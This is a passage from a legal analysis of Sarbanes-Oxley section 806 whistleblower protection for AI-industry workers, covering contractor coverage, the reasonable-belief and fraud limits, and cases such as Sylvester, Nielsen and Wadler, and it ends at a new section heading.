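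METR could still argue that it is not a contractor, a word section 806 does not define. In a 2018 aviation case, the Ninth Circuit considered the ARB's decision that a labor union was an airline's "contractor" because the two had signed a collective bargaining agreement. The judges did not have to settle the point, but in a footnote they called the ARB's view "strangely literal". They wrote that it confused hiring someone to do a job with being a party to any contract, and quoted a dictionary that defines a contractor as one who "formally undertakes to do something for another". The aviation law has its own, narrower definition, so the footnote is only a hint about what the word means in section 806.

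An evaluator that charges a fee for testing a model plainly meets the dictionary definition of a contractor. METR's status is less clear if it takes no fee and has signed only an agreement about access and confidentiality. Anthropic benefits from the testing and can point to it when customers ask about safety, which suggests that METR is doing something for Anthropic. But METR's purpose is to inform the public, including about things that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, and METR's lawyers would surely quote that comparison, because a bank examiner is not the bank's contractor.

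Perversely, the more independent an evaluator is, the weaker the claim of an employee it dismisses. A consultant at a firm that Anthropic pays for a flattering report would have a stronger claim than a METR researcher who works only for the public.

If Anthropic itself punishes the researcher, for example by canceling only her access after she complains, it does not matter whether METR is a contractor, because Anthropic is a covered company. She would have to show that she is "an employee" under section 806, probably by using the Labor Department's definition. She would also have to show that losing her access changed the terms of her job at METR, which seems true if her whole job is to test models at Anthropic. But if Anthropic ends its arrangement with METR, METR has no claim of its own, because section 806 protects only individuals.

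### People who work for themselves

Section 806 forbids a contractor to retaliate, and the person it protects is "an employee". The word "contractor" causes confusion because many people use it to mean a freelancer. A self-employed security tester who attacks a covered company's models for a daily fee may be a contractor under the statute. If she is, the law forbids her to punish her own assistant for reporting fraud, but her status as a contractor does not protect her if the company cancels her next job.

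*Lawson* does not help a freelancer, since Lawson and Zang were both ordinary employees of FMR. She has to argue that she is really an employee of the company or of the firm that found her the work. When a federal law uses the word "employee" without defining it, the Supreme Court has told judges to look at the whole working relationship, especially how much the hiring company controls how the person does the work. Someone who chooses her own hours, uses her own tools and serves five clients is probably not an employee, but a "freelance" grader who must log in at nine, follow a script and ask permission to take a day off may well be one, whatever her contract calls her.

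Baskett's case shows that a written agreement need not settle whether someone is an employee. The research firm said its partnership agreement made her a partner, not an employee. Baskett replied that the firm did not follow the agreement in practice and treated her like any other member of staff. The judge refused to decide the question on the documents and let her gather evidence, although her section 806 claim failed for a different reason. The Labor Department's rules define an employee more broadly than the usual test does, as someone "working for" a covered person. That could include a freelancer if a court accepts the definition.

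Whether a worker is an employee matters a great deal in data labeling, where many firms sign up graders as independent contractors and pay them by the task. A thousand people at a labeling firm could be working on a covered company's models, with very few of them clearly the labeling firm's employees.

### When a private lab is the contractor

OpenAI is still private, but it supplies models to Microsoft and many other listed companies. If that makes it their contractor, section 806 forbids it to punish its own employees for some reports. Anthropic's staff could have made the same argument before the company was listed, and the staff of any private lab with listed customers can make it now. Petrie could try it if she worked for such a lab.

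OpenAI's long, close relationship with Microsoft should satisfy any duration requirement. Coverage depends on the work OpenAI does for Microsoft. OpenAI also buys computing from Microsoft, but being a customer does not make it a contractor. In an earlier case, the Seventh Circuit wrote that buying a box of rubber bands from Walmart does not bring a private organization under section 806. Kahn quoted the line in *Anthony*, and it applies equally to buying billions of dollars of cloud computing.

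In the first hypothetical case, an OpenAI employee reports that the company has misled Microsoft. OpenAI tells Microsoft that a new model failed 2 percent of its security tests, when the true figure was 9 percent. Microsoft pays for the model and builds it into its products. The employee objects and loses her job. Her report concerns OpenAI's work for Microsoft, but Microsoft is the victim, as Merck was in *Gibney*. A judge who follows that decision will dismiss her claim unless she has evidence that the lie was likely to reach Microsoft's shareholders. She might, for example, have known that Microsoft was about to repeat the 2 percent figure to them. She could then argue that the case involves a scheme engineered by the contractor rather than just an overpriced product.

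An OpenAI employee who reports fraud could also try to connect it with Microsoft's investors through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but section 806 might still not protect her. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss, so a lie about OpenAI's revenue could end up in Microsoft's own accounts and mislead its shareholders directly. However, OpenAI would be supplying those numbers as a company in which Microsoft has invested, not as a supplier of models, and the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that section 806 does not apply to a contractor acting "in some other capacity". She could therefore lose because OpenAI was not acting as a contractor when it lied about its revenue. If the lie was about the model instead, she could lose because Microsoft was only a victim. On Scalia's reading she would have a claim in both cases, provided that she reasonably believed she was reporting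 wire fraud.

An employee who reports that OpenAI is helping a customer deceive its shareholders has a much better case. Suppose a listed insurance company hires OpenAI to build a system that decides claims, and OpenAI's engineers work with the insurer's staff for several months. The system gets one case in five wrong, but the insurer wants to tell investors that it is 98 percent accurate and asks OpenAI for a test report that supports the figure. An engineer refuses to write it and tells her manager why, and OpenAI dismisses her. This is very close to what Congress feared after Enron, with an AI lab in place of the accounting firm. Her claim should proceed even under Kahn's strict test, because she worked on the contract and saw first-hand a fraud that the public company was committing.

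The claim becomes weaker if the insurer is one of many customers with a standard subscription. Suppose an OpenAI employee who looks for misuse of ChatGPT notices the insurer's finance department using it to invent figures for an annual report. She tells her manager, who fires her to avoid losing the account. The fraud is again the public company's, and she is a witness to it. But a judge could decide that OpenAI is a vendor and not a contractor, because it sold the insurer the same product it sells to everyone. The employee would have a reasonable argument, but neither Sotomayor's opinion nor the later cases contain an example like this one.

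## What a report must be about

Section 806 protects Petrie's message about the false safety figure only if she reasonably believed that publishing the figure was one of the six listed kinds of violation. This rule, the fraud limit, excludes many true and serious complaints. From 2006 to 2011, the Labor Department also applied it in a way that favored employees who could describe a violation as a securities lawyer would.

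### The six kinds of violation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) lists the four crimes only by section number, so their elements come from other statutes and court decisions.

A person commits mail fraud by using the post or a private courier in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. The person must intend to cheat, and the scheme must involve a material lie, meaning one that could influence the victim's decision, but the scheme does not have to succeed. The property can be intangible. In *Carpenter v US*, a Wall Street Journal columnist had leaked his columns to stock traders before publication. The Supreme Court upheld his fraud convictions because the newspaper's confidential information was its property.

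Wire fraud is the same crime committed by telephone, e-mail, internet or broadcast across a state or national border. A lie that takes nobody's money or property is neither mail nor wire fraud, however much harm it does. But the victim does not have to end up poorer overall. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the wire fraud conviction of a contractor who won work on Pennsylvania bridges by lying about who would supply the paint. It held that a material lie told to obtain a contract can be wire fraud even if the liar never meant to cause a financial loss.

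Bank fraud is a scheme to defraud a financial institution, or to get its money or property by lying. Financial institutions include insured banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders, but not ordinary venture capital funds. A finance executive named Gloss raised a possible case at Tata Chemicals North America, which makes soda ash. He found that the company had not sent its bank some financial statements that a loan agreement required. In June 2026 the Administrative Review Board held that a judge was wrong to dismiss this part of his claim, because Gloss might reasonably have believed that certifying compliance without those statements was bank fraud.

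The securities fraud that section 806 refers to is a crime Congress created in the same 2002 Act. A person commits it by scheming to defraud someone in connection with a covered company's securities, or to get money or property by lying in connection with their purchase or sale. Lying to a private lab's investors is not this crime, but it may well be wire fraud.

The SEC's rules are the broadest item on the list for anyone whose work involves a company's accounts. The best known, Rule 10b-5, bans deception in connection with buying or selling any security, listed or not. An investor who sues under it must prove that someone knowingly or recklessly made a material false or misleading statement or omission, that she relied on it, and that it caused her to lose money. Other SEC rules can be broken without fraud. Rule 13b2-1 forbids anyone to falsify a company's books, and other rules require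 companies to follow standard accounting principles.

These rules can cover a report that seems to be about something else. Gloss had told his employer's auditors that the company was under investigation for false reports about dust emissions, which could lead to environmental fines. According to the Administrative Review Board, the chief executive at first expected penalties of more than $1 million, but later removed planned increases in the money set aside for them. The judge thought section 806 didn't cover a dispute over environmental fines. The Board reversed that decision because Gloss was trying to make sure the accounts reflected the fines correctly. It also held that an employee is still protected even if raising such problems is part of his job.

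The sixth category, violations of federal law on fraud against shareholders, overlaps with the others. It covers rules and also statutes, such as section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, under which the SEC wrote Rule 10b-5.

### The two halves of reasonable belief

An employee has to show that she believed someone had committed a violation, and that a reasonable person in her position could have believed it. Lawyers call these the subjective and objective parts of the test. She does not have to prove that the violation happened.

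The subjective part concerns what she actually thought. If Petrie thought the 2 percent figure was bad science but never thought it broke the law, she fails this part. An e-mail in which she told a friend "it's legal, but it stinks" could lose her the case. Employers look for such evidence, and they also argue that the employee reported a problem only to protect her job.

For the objective part, a judge asks whether someone with the same facts, training and experience could reasonably hold the belief. The Administrative Review Board's *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011) cites a Pennsylvania case in which a court made allowance for an employee's limited education and said it might have expected more of a legal expert. A securities lawyer who misreads Rule 10b-5 is therefore more likely to fail this part than a nurse who does. An engineer with a doctorate is somewhere in between,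 because she is not an expert on securities but a judge may expect her to know whether a test result is false.

An employee can be wrong about what she reports and still be protected. In 2016 the SEC ordered International Game Technology, a maker of slot machines, to pay $500,000 for firing an employee who had reported that its accounting might distort its financial statements. The company fired him the same day an internal investigation concluded that the accounting was fine. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* explains that he was still protected because his mistake was reasonable. The SEC brought the case under the Dodd-Frank Act, but the same principle applies to section 806.

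She can also report a violation before it happens, if she knows facts that make it likely. Otherwise an employee who saw a lie in a draft annual report would have to wait until the company had filed it. She doesn't have to explain to her manager why her belief is reasonable. She can prove that later, though it will be much easier if her message included her reasons.

### Platone and the demand for precision

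The ARB made the test much harder to meet in *Platone v. FLYi* (2006). Platone worked for an airline and told her managers about "billing discrepancies". According to Littler, the ARB held that a report must relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed violations. It also held that a report of mail or wire fraud must concern conduct that was at least "adverse to investors' interests". Platone lost, and several federal appeals courts adopted the "definitively and specifically" requirement.

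The phrase came from a law on nuclear power. That law protects several specific acts by employees and "any other action" that helps to carry out its purposes. Courts worried that this last clause could cover almost anything, so they required a definite and specific link to nuclear safety. The ARB applied the same kind of requirement to section 806, even though section 806 has no comparable clause and Congress had listed the kinds of violation it covers.

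The *Platone* standard was awkward to apply because employees usually report facts, such as a bill that looks wrong or a missing test, and leave it to someone else to work out which law applies. Under that standard, a company could fire a person who had described a fraud accurately and then win because she had not connected it clearly enough to the statute.

### The nurses' charts at Parexel

Parexel, a publicly traded company, tested drugs for manufacturers at a hospital in Baltimore. In March 2006 Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that the charts of four people in an AstraZeneca study did not show when they had taken some cognitive tests. She pointed this out to a colleague, who filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer told the study's coordinator that staff were reporting false data, and the coordinator replied that it was "no big deal".

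Kathy Sylvester, a manager responsible for the accuracy of the clinical data, had seen the exchange and reported it too. In May she complained that the same colleague had recorded false times for blood samples in three companies' drug trials. If the times are wrong, the analysis of how a drug moves through the body is wrong as well.

Both women said they suffered for it. Co-workers called Neuschafer the "Parexel police", and one of the people she had accused physically attacked her. Parexel sent both women warning letters. It fired Sylvester in June for being "not a team player" and Neuschafer in August because her personality "did not fit in".

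A Labor Department judge dismissed the employees' claims in 2007 without hearing evidence. They had reported breaches of drug-testing standards but had not mentioned fraud, shareholders, securities or the SEC. Under *Platone*, the judge had good reason to dismiss the claims.

The Administrative Review Board reversed him in May 2011, after inviting argument from the SEC, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others. It called the *Platone* standard "an inappropriate test" that judges had often applied too strictly. The test is whether the employee reported conduct that she reasonably believed to be a listed violation. The ARB added that she need not describe a violation that has already happened, show that it would hurt shareholders, or prove or even approximate the separate elements of fraud, such as intent and financial loss. The ARB kept one limit, that some complaints may be too trivial to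 count.

One member, Luis Corchado, thought the majority had left room for judges to use the *Platone* test again, because it had criticized the test without quite forbidding it. He wrote separately that "definitively" and "specifically" contradict the statute. In his view, a report's precision is only one piece of the evidence.

*Sylvester* is the most useful precedent for an AI safety engineer because it concerned employees who objected to false test data. But the ARB did not hold that section 806 protects every complaint about false test data. The employees' allegations, which the ARB had to accept as true at that stage, connected the false data with money and investors. Parexel had repeatedly told its shareholders that it strictly followed the testing standards, and its clients could cancel their contracts on 30 to 60 days' notice. The employees alleged that managers had hidden the problem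 to protect revenue, the share price and their own bonuses, and that Parexel had sent the false data by mail and over the internet.

### How the appeals courts responded

Federal appeals courts did not have to accept *Sylvester*. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first to consider it closely, in a case brought by Jeffrey Wiest. Wiest was an accountant at Tyco Electronics, which was under close audit scrutiny after a fraud scandal. He objected to how the company planned to account for the costs of staff events, including one at the Atlantis resort in the Bahamas.

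In *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* (2013), the Third Circuit revived part of Wiest's claim. According to LexPlug's *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch*, the court deferred to the ARB's new reading and dropped the requirement of a definite and specific link. Wiest's reports about Atlantis and another resort event passed the test, but his other complaints did not. Judge Kent Jordan disagreed with the majority. A skeptical passage in *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* says that the Parexel employees had complained about drug-testing protocols and called it securities fraud, and that the ARB "in effect said 'good enough.'" The company won in 2016 because Wiest could not show that his reports had contributed to his losing his job.

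The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled the same way in a case about fire safety. Christian Nielsen was a fire engineering manager who said he worked for AECOM, a large American engineering company. His job was to make sure that his subordinates' plans met fire-safety standards. One subordinate, Naung Hann, was letting designs go out marked as approved when he had not reviewed them.

Nielsen reported this to several managers in the Dubai office in March and June 2011. They held meetings about Hann but took no action, so Nielsen told other executives that he could not keep working there unless they resolved it. The company fired him on June 23 and gave differing explanations. Three days later he complained to the chief executive for the Middle East, without success. In July he contacted the compliance team in the United States, which promised an independent investigation. In August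 the company told him that the investigators had found no wrongdoing and that his dismissal was justified. It refused to show him their report.

A Labor Department judge rejected Nielsen's complaint because the events had taken place abroad, and he then sued in New York. He argued that the false approvals exposed AECOM to "extreme financial risk" and were therefore a potential fraud on its shareholders.

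In *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014), the Second Circuit agreed with *Sylvester* that the *Platone* test was wrong, partly because few employees have the training to recognize a legal violation. The court still ruled against Nielsen, without reaching the question of geography, because the link to shareholders was "simply too tenuous". His complaint described one employee who had failed to check some designs. It did not allege that federal law required the checks, that AECOM had submitted the designs to any outside body, or that the designs created a particular danger or were connected with an important project.

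Nielsen might have had a stronger case if he had focused on AECOM's clients. If they had paid for reviewed designs and received unreviewed ones, someone could reasonably suspect a scheme to take their money by deception. But the Second Circuit noted that his complaint described no scheme to take money or property, and that he had abandoned his mail and wire fraud arguments. He may have been entirely right about the fire risk, but section 806 does not protect a report just because it shows that a building is unsafe.

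The judges contrasted his case with others that had been allowed to proceed. In one, an employee said an advertising firm had deliberately overbilled its largest client, IBM, and inflated its reported revenue. In another, a bank employee reported a client with inconsistent financial statements, identity documents she could not verify, and odd money transfers.

The Sixth Circuit adopted *Sylvester*'s approach in *Rhinehimer v. U.S. Bancorp Investments* (2015). Michael Rhinehimer, a financial planner, told a superior that a colleague had made unsuitable trades for an elderly client whose mind was failing. The bank's investment firm fired him, and a jury awarded him $250,000. On appeal, the firm argued that he had needed facts to support every element of that kind of fraud, including his colleague's intent to deceive. The court rejected this argument and upheld the award. Requiring such facts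 would have left most honest reports unprotected, because an employee who can see that a trade or a number is wrong seldom knows what the person responsible was thinking.

The *Sylvester* standard is generous to employees, but it still requires their belief to be objectively reasonable. Oracle fired a sales executive named Beacom after he complained that his boss was giving false revenue forecasts. In 2016 the Eighth Circuit adopted the *Sylvester* standard but held that Beacom could not reasonably have believed that Oracle was defrauding its investors. The forecasts were wrong by about $10 million, a small amount for a company with revenue in the billions.

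### Whether mail and wire fraud must hurt shareholders

If a covered company cheats its customers, it has probably committed wire fraud, but its shareholders may even have gained. Whether section 806 protects an employee who objects depends on the last five words of the section's list of violations, "relating to fraud against shareholders".

Employers argue that the phrase "relating to fraud against shareholders" limits every item on section 806's list. In "plates, cups and glasses made of plastic", the last three words naturally describe the plates too. If section 806 works the same way, it protects employees only for reporting mail fraud against shareholders, wire fraud against shareholders, and so on. Employers add that Congress passed the Act to protect investors, and that without this limit section 806 would cover nearly every kind of business dishonesty.

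Employees answer that "relating to fraud against shareholders" limits only the item next to it, "any provision of Federal law". Similarly, in "bread, milk and cheese made by monks", the words "made by monks" would normally describe only the cheese. This is a standard rule of interpretation, though judges will depart from it if the context points the other way. There is also no comma before "relating", which would have suggested that the phrase applies to the whole list. And Congress had already defined mail, wire and bank fraud in statutes that do not mention shareholders. The victim of bank fraud, for example, is normally the bank.

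Trial judges disagreed about whether the shareholder phrase applied to the whole list. A federal judge in Chicago ruled in 2006 that it did. The Massachusetts judge who first heard *Lawson* ruled the same way, according to the Department of Labor's *Fraud Against Shareholders as Element of Protected Activity under SOX, Section 806*, but the First Circuit reversed his decision on other grounds. Judges in Georgia and New York ruled for employees in 2007 and 2008. A Pennsylvania court accepted in 2008 that using an illegally obtained database to win business could be wire fraud under section 806, regardless of its effect on investors.

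The leading appeals court decision arose from a Lockheed Martin program that matched employees with soldiers in Iraq as pen pals. Andrea Brown, a communications director in Colorado, heard from a colleague that a vice president was having affairs with some of the soldiers. The colleague feared that the vice president was using company money for hotels, limousines and a laptop. Brown understood that Lockheed passed most such expenses on to its customer, the US government. In May 2006 she took the complaint to the head of human resources, who promised her anonymity. The head of human resources then named Brown in an e-mail about the complaint as someone who should know about the allegations.

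According to the Tenth Circuit's *Lockheed Martin Corp. v. Admin. Review Bd.* (2013), her performance ratings fell afterward, and she lost her title, staff and office. The company moved her to a visitors' room that also held office supplies and canned food for a charity drive. In January 2008 she arrived to find someone else working there, had a breakdown and went on medical leave.

If there was a fraud, the government was its most obvious victim, so Lockheed argued that Brown had no protection. The court disagreed. Littler's *Tenth Circuit Adopts Broad View* quotes its reasoning that the statute's "plain, unambiguous text" lists six separate categories. If every category had to involve fraud against shareholders, the last would cover all of them, and Congress would have had no reason to list the others. Brown kept her award, which Justia's *Lockheed Martin v. DOL* (2013) lists as reinstatement,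 back pay, medical expenses and $75,000 for non-economic harm.

The employees' reading is the better one. Congress could have written only "fraud against shareholders." The Administrative Review Board also pointed out that the Act's fraud provisions go beyond securities. One of them punishes anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation of any kind. The employers' best argument is about consequences, and it has some force, since a law that Congress wrote for Enron's investors now protects someone who reports padded travel expenses. Justice Sotomayor's babysitter example in *Lawson* depended on this breadth.

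An employee should still explain how the fraud could affect investors, if she honestly can. Some appeals courts have not decided the question, and trial judges have been stricter with contractors' employees.

### Van Asdale and Wadler in California

Federal judges in California have to follow the Ninth Circuit, whose two main decisions on this subject both involved company lawyers.

Shawn and Lena Van Asdale, a married couple, were in-house lawyers at International Game Technology, the company that the SEC later penalized. They came to suspect that a rival had hidden a serious weakness in a valuable patent before the company bought it. They told their superiors that there might have been shareholder fraud, and the company fired them both in 2004. A trial judge dismissed their claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009). The couple had to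 show only that they reasonably believed there might have been fraud and lost their jobs "for even suggesting further inquiry", without proving the fraud itself. The court called this a "minimal threshold requirement".

However, the Ninth Circuit wrote the decision two years before *Sylvester* and accepted *Platone*'s requirement of a definite and specific link. It also said that an employee who suspects shareholder fraud needs a theory that at least approximates the elements of securities fraud. The court has since cited *Sylvester* with approval, but a later panel of three judges normally cannot overrule an earlier one. A California employee would therefore be wise to identify the false statement, say why it would matter to investors, and give some reason to think it was not an innocent mistake.

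Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of laboratory equipment. In February 2013 he told the board's audit committee that the company's staff in China had probably broken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials and requires listed companies to keep accurate books. He had found extra free products in shipments and sales contracts without the usual anti-bribery terms. Outside lawyers investigated and reported on June 4 that they found no evidence of a violation in China. The chief executive fired Wadler three days later. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $11 million.

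In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019), the Ninth Circuit set aside the section 806 part of the verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the bribery and bookkeeping sections of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act were SEC rules. They are statutes, which Congress passed and the SEC only helps to enforce. The court thought the wording of section 806 made the difference clear, since it lists a "rule or regulation" of the SEC separately from a provision of federal "law".

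This distinction can decide a case. An employee who reports only that her company bribed a foreign official has not reported a breach of an SEC rule. If she also reports that someone recorded the bribe as a consulting fee, she has reported one, because Rule 13b2-1 bans false entries in the books. Employees who report breaches of other federal statutes, such as those on privacy or exports, face the same difficulty.

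The Ninth Circuit held that a properly instructed jury could still find for Wadler, because he might reasonably have suspected false bookkeeping even though the investigators found none. It sent the claim back for the trial judge to decide whether to hold a new trial, and left the judge free to consider whether Wadler had also reported fraud against shareholders. It did not require him to connect the suspected false bookkeeping to such fraud, which suggests that in California reporting a suspected breach of an SEC rule is enough on its own.

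Wadler also kept most of his award, nearly $8 million plus interest. The mistake about SEC rules did not affect his separate claim that the dismissal violated California public policy. The court took away the $2.96 million he had won under the Dodd-Frank Act because he had not reported to the SEC.

### Sylvester after Loper Bright

Under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider an agency's view. ALFA International's *Loper Bright 2.0* quotes the Court's explanation that the weight of that view depends on factors such as thoroughness, sound reasoning and consistency.

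Employers can argue that courts need not follow *Sylvester*, because it is an agency's decision. Its weak point is consistency, since the ARB had taken the opposite view five years earlier. Some lawyers thought that courts should never have deferred to the agency on section 806. Meindertsma (2019), in *Whistling in Chevronland*, argued that Congress had given these cases to both the Labor Department and the courts, so neither should have to follow the other's reading.

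The main rule in *Sylvester* will probably survive. The statute contains the words "reasonably believes" but not "definitively and specifically." In *Nielsen*, the Second Circuit expressly avoided relying on *Chevron* and followed the ARB because it found the ARB's reasoning persuasive, which *Loper Bright* still allows. In Brown's case, the Tenth Circuit relied mainly on the text of section 806, and Employment Law Group's *Tenth Circuit Gives Another Win to Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblowers* notes that the court mentioned deference only as a fallback. *Wiest* depended on *Chevron*, but the Supreme Court said that *Loper Bright* does not by itself undo earlier decisions that did so. Trial judges in Pennsylvania therefore still have to follow *Wiest*.

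Employers have a better chance of defeating the ARB's position that an employee need not approximate the elements of fraud. The First, Fifth and Ninth Circuits had used those elements to judge whether a belief was reasonable. In a footnote to *Nielsen*, the Second Circuit said it was "less certain" that the ARB was right about this, or about its view that the violation need not be material. A court that now reads the statute afresh could keep the reasonable-belief test and still expect an educated employee to have some idea of who was deceiving whom, and about what.

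Two years after *Loper Bright*, the ARB repeated in Gloss's case that he needed only a reasonable belief and did not have to prove the elements of bank fraud.

The same decision includes a ruling on coverage that could help OpenAI's staff. Tata Chemicals North America, a private company, owned 75 percent of a soda ash business. Owens-Illinois, a listed company, owned the other 25 percent and, like Microsoft with OpenAI, reported on the business by the equity method instead of consolidating it. The Administrative Review Board held that this was enough, because section 806 covers a private company as an "affiliate" if a listed company owns 20 to 50 percent of it and includes its financial information by the equity method, even in the notes to the accounts.

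Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent seems to fit that description. After *Gloss*, OpenAI's employees have a serious argument, at least before the Labor Department, that section 806 already covers them, although older decisions such as *Mann* weigh against it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 have the same argument, but they would still have to satisfy the fraud limit and the rest of the statute. Their deadline for complaining to OSHA is April 7, 2027, at the latest. GFiber's staff might also stay covered after Alphabet cuts its stake to 49.99 percent.

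OpenAI could argue that Microsoft has less influence over it than Owens-Illinois had over the soda ash business, where Owens-Illinois held a quarter of the seats on the committee in charge and a veto over some spending. It could also argue that an equity-method entry is not the affiliate's own "financial information". The National Law Review's *ARB Potentially Expands SOX Coverage for Private Companies* (2026) predicts that employers will find the ruling a surprising expansion. "Affiliate" is less clear than "reasonably believes", and since *Loper Bright* a federal court can decide for itself what "affiliate" means.

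## Which AI concerns meet the fraud limit

Nielsen was worried about fires, and he lost because his complaint described no fraud. An AI engineer who reports only that a model is dangerous will probably lose for the same reason. None of the six listed violations is building or releasing a dangerous product, so being right does not help her, even if the company's own tests prove it.

Her report needs something more, most often a false statement. If the company has told investors or customers that its model refuses all requests for help with chemical weapons, and she knows that it does not, she may be reporting a scheme to get their money by deceit. The company may also have failed to make a disclosure that an SEC rule required. SEC rules require a covered company to have "disclosure controls", procedures for getting important information to the people who write its public reports. In 2023 the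 games publisher Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had no such procedures for complaints of workplace misconduct. An AI company that kept alarming test results from the executives who sign its filings might be breaking the same rule.

The table sorts six reports that an employee of a covered company might make to her manager. In each case, she is assumed to believe what she reports and to have good evidence of the facts.

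| Report | Under section 806 |
|---|---|
| A model may help someone build a weapon | Likely unprotected |
| Managers skipped safety tests that a securities filing says the company runs | Likely protected |
| A colleague altered benchmark results to win a customer | Arguable |
| Executives hid a serious security breach from investors | Likely protected |
| The company overstated its AI revenue | Likely protected |
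| The company trained a model on data without permission | Likely unprotected |

### A model that may help build weapons

In a hypothetical case, an engineer finds that a new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, and she tells her manager not to release it. The company releases it anyway and fires her. Releasing the model may be reckless, but nobody in this case has lied.

Her lawyer might argue that a disaster would ruin the shareholders, who know nothing about the risk. Nielsen made a similar argument about his employer's finances, and it failed. If a threat to the share price were enough, section 806 would protect complaints about almost any bad business decision. AI companies also warn investors about such risks in general terms. Microsoft stated in its annual report for the year to June 2024 that "AI algorithms or training methodologies may be flawed". A shareholder who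 had read that would struggle to claim that Microsoft promised safe models.

The answer would change if the company had sold the model to a customer by claiming that outside experts had tested it and found no such problem, because the engineer would then be reporting a lie told to get a contract.

People who report physical dangers at technology companies sometimes bring claims under section 806. Ashley Gjovik worked at Apple from 2015 until Apple fired her in September 2021. Her best-known complaint was that her office stood on polluted land and might be exposing staff to toxic vapor. Apple said it had fired her for disclosing confidential information. Gjovik (2023), in *Original Complaint*, which she filed without a lawyer, listed section 806 as her first claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s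 Motion to Dismiss* (2024), counted fifteen claims and dismissed some of them. In April 2025 the same court (2025) refused to let her appeal early over the dismissed claims or amend her complaint again. The case is a poor test of the fraud limit because it includes so many claims and she filed it without a lawyer, but exposing staff to toxic vapor is not fraud unless the company has lied about it to someone whose money it wanted.

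### Safety tests that a filing says the company runs

Most of what technology companies tell investors about AI safety is too vague to be false. Alphabet said in its annual report for 2023 that its approach to AI must be "both bold and responsible". An engineer who thinks Alphabet has not been responsible enough cannot point to a fact that contradicts this statement. Judges call such language "puffery" and assume that no sensible investor relies on it.

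A definite claim, by contrast, may break Rule 10b-5 if it is false. For example, a company's annual report might state that it tests every new model for biological and cyber risks before release, when managers have skipped the biological tests to meet a launch date. An engineer who points out both the missing tests and the sentence in the report has described a false statement to investors. The company will answer that no investor cares about one set of tests, but she needs only reasonable grounds for thinking that the claim might matter to investors. The company's decision to put the claim in a securities filing is some evidence that it did. Parexel's statements to its shareholders helped Sylvester in the same way.

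The statement does not have to be in a filing. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over its claims about its own security, after Russian hackers used its software to break into its customers' networks. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*, the judge allowed fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website but dismissed those based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts. The Security Statement made specific claims, for instance about passwords and access to data, while the promotional material was mostly puffery. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Petrie's employer also published its false figure outside its filings, and the ruling suggests this could still be securities fraud if investors were likely to rely on the figure.

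Investors have also sued over statements about whether a product harms its users. In September 2024 a California judge let part of a shareholder suit against Meta proceed. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2025) reports that some of the surviving claims concern Meta's statements about Instagram's effect on young people.

That ruling could matter to Meta's staff. Six whistleblowers gave a Senate committee information for a September 2025 hearing on whether Meta had concealed research into child safety. In July 2026 Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Meta that two of them, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, were alleging retaliation. Section 806 may well protect a report to Congress that the company concealed research contradicting what it had told investors, but it does not protect a report merely because it shows that a product harms children.

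### Benchmark results altered to win a customer

In a hypothetical case, a hospital chain asks an AI company how often its model misreads X-rays. A salesman deletes the worst results and e-mails the rest, and the chain signs a $30 million contract. This looks like wire fraud. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Kousisis v. United States (2025), the company cannot defend itself by showing that the model was worth the price.

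An engineer in Colorado who reports this should be protected, because the Tenth Circuit held in the Lockheed case that the victims of the fraud don't have to be shareholders. In California she would have a good argument but apparently no binding decision to support it. Her case is stronger if the company repeats the accuracy figure to investors, or if the contract is large enough to matter to them.

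Many complaints about benchmarks fall short of fraud. Companies often publish the best of several runs, or choose tests on which their model does well. An engineer who calls that misleading may be right, but she will have more trouble showing that she reasonably believed it was a crime than if someone had changed the numbers. A falsified score on a public leaderboard is somewhere in between, because it is clearly a lie but not one told to an obvious buyer.

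### A breach hidden from investors

If thieves copy the weights of a listed company's best model, the billions of numbers that make it work, and executives conceal the theft, an engineer who reports the concealment is reporting a breach of an SEC rule. She may therefore not need to show any wider fraud. The rule, adopted in 2023, requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the company may not put off that decision without good reason.

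A company can also mislead investors by describing a breach as something that might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its list of risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook, now Meta, still faces a similar suit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of users. In February 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of that suit proceed on the investors' fourth amended complaint, in another *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

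Section 806 protects reports about security weaknesses much less reliably than reports about breaches. Nearly every company has weaknesses, and an engineer who warns that hackers could get in has not yet accused anyone of deceiving investors.

### Baig v. Meta

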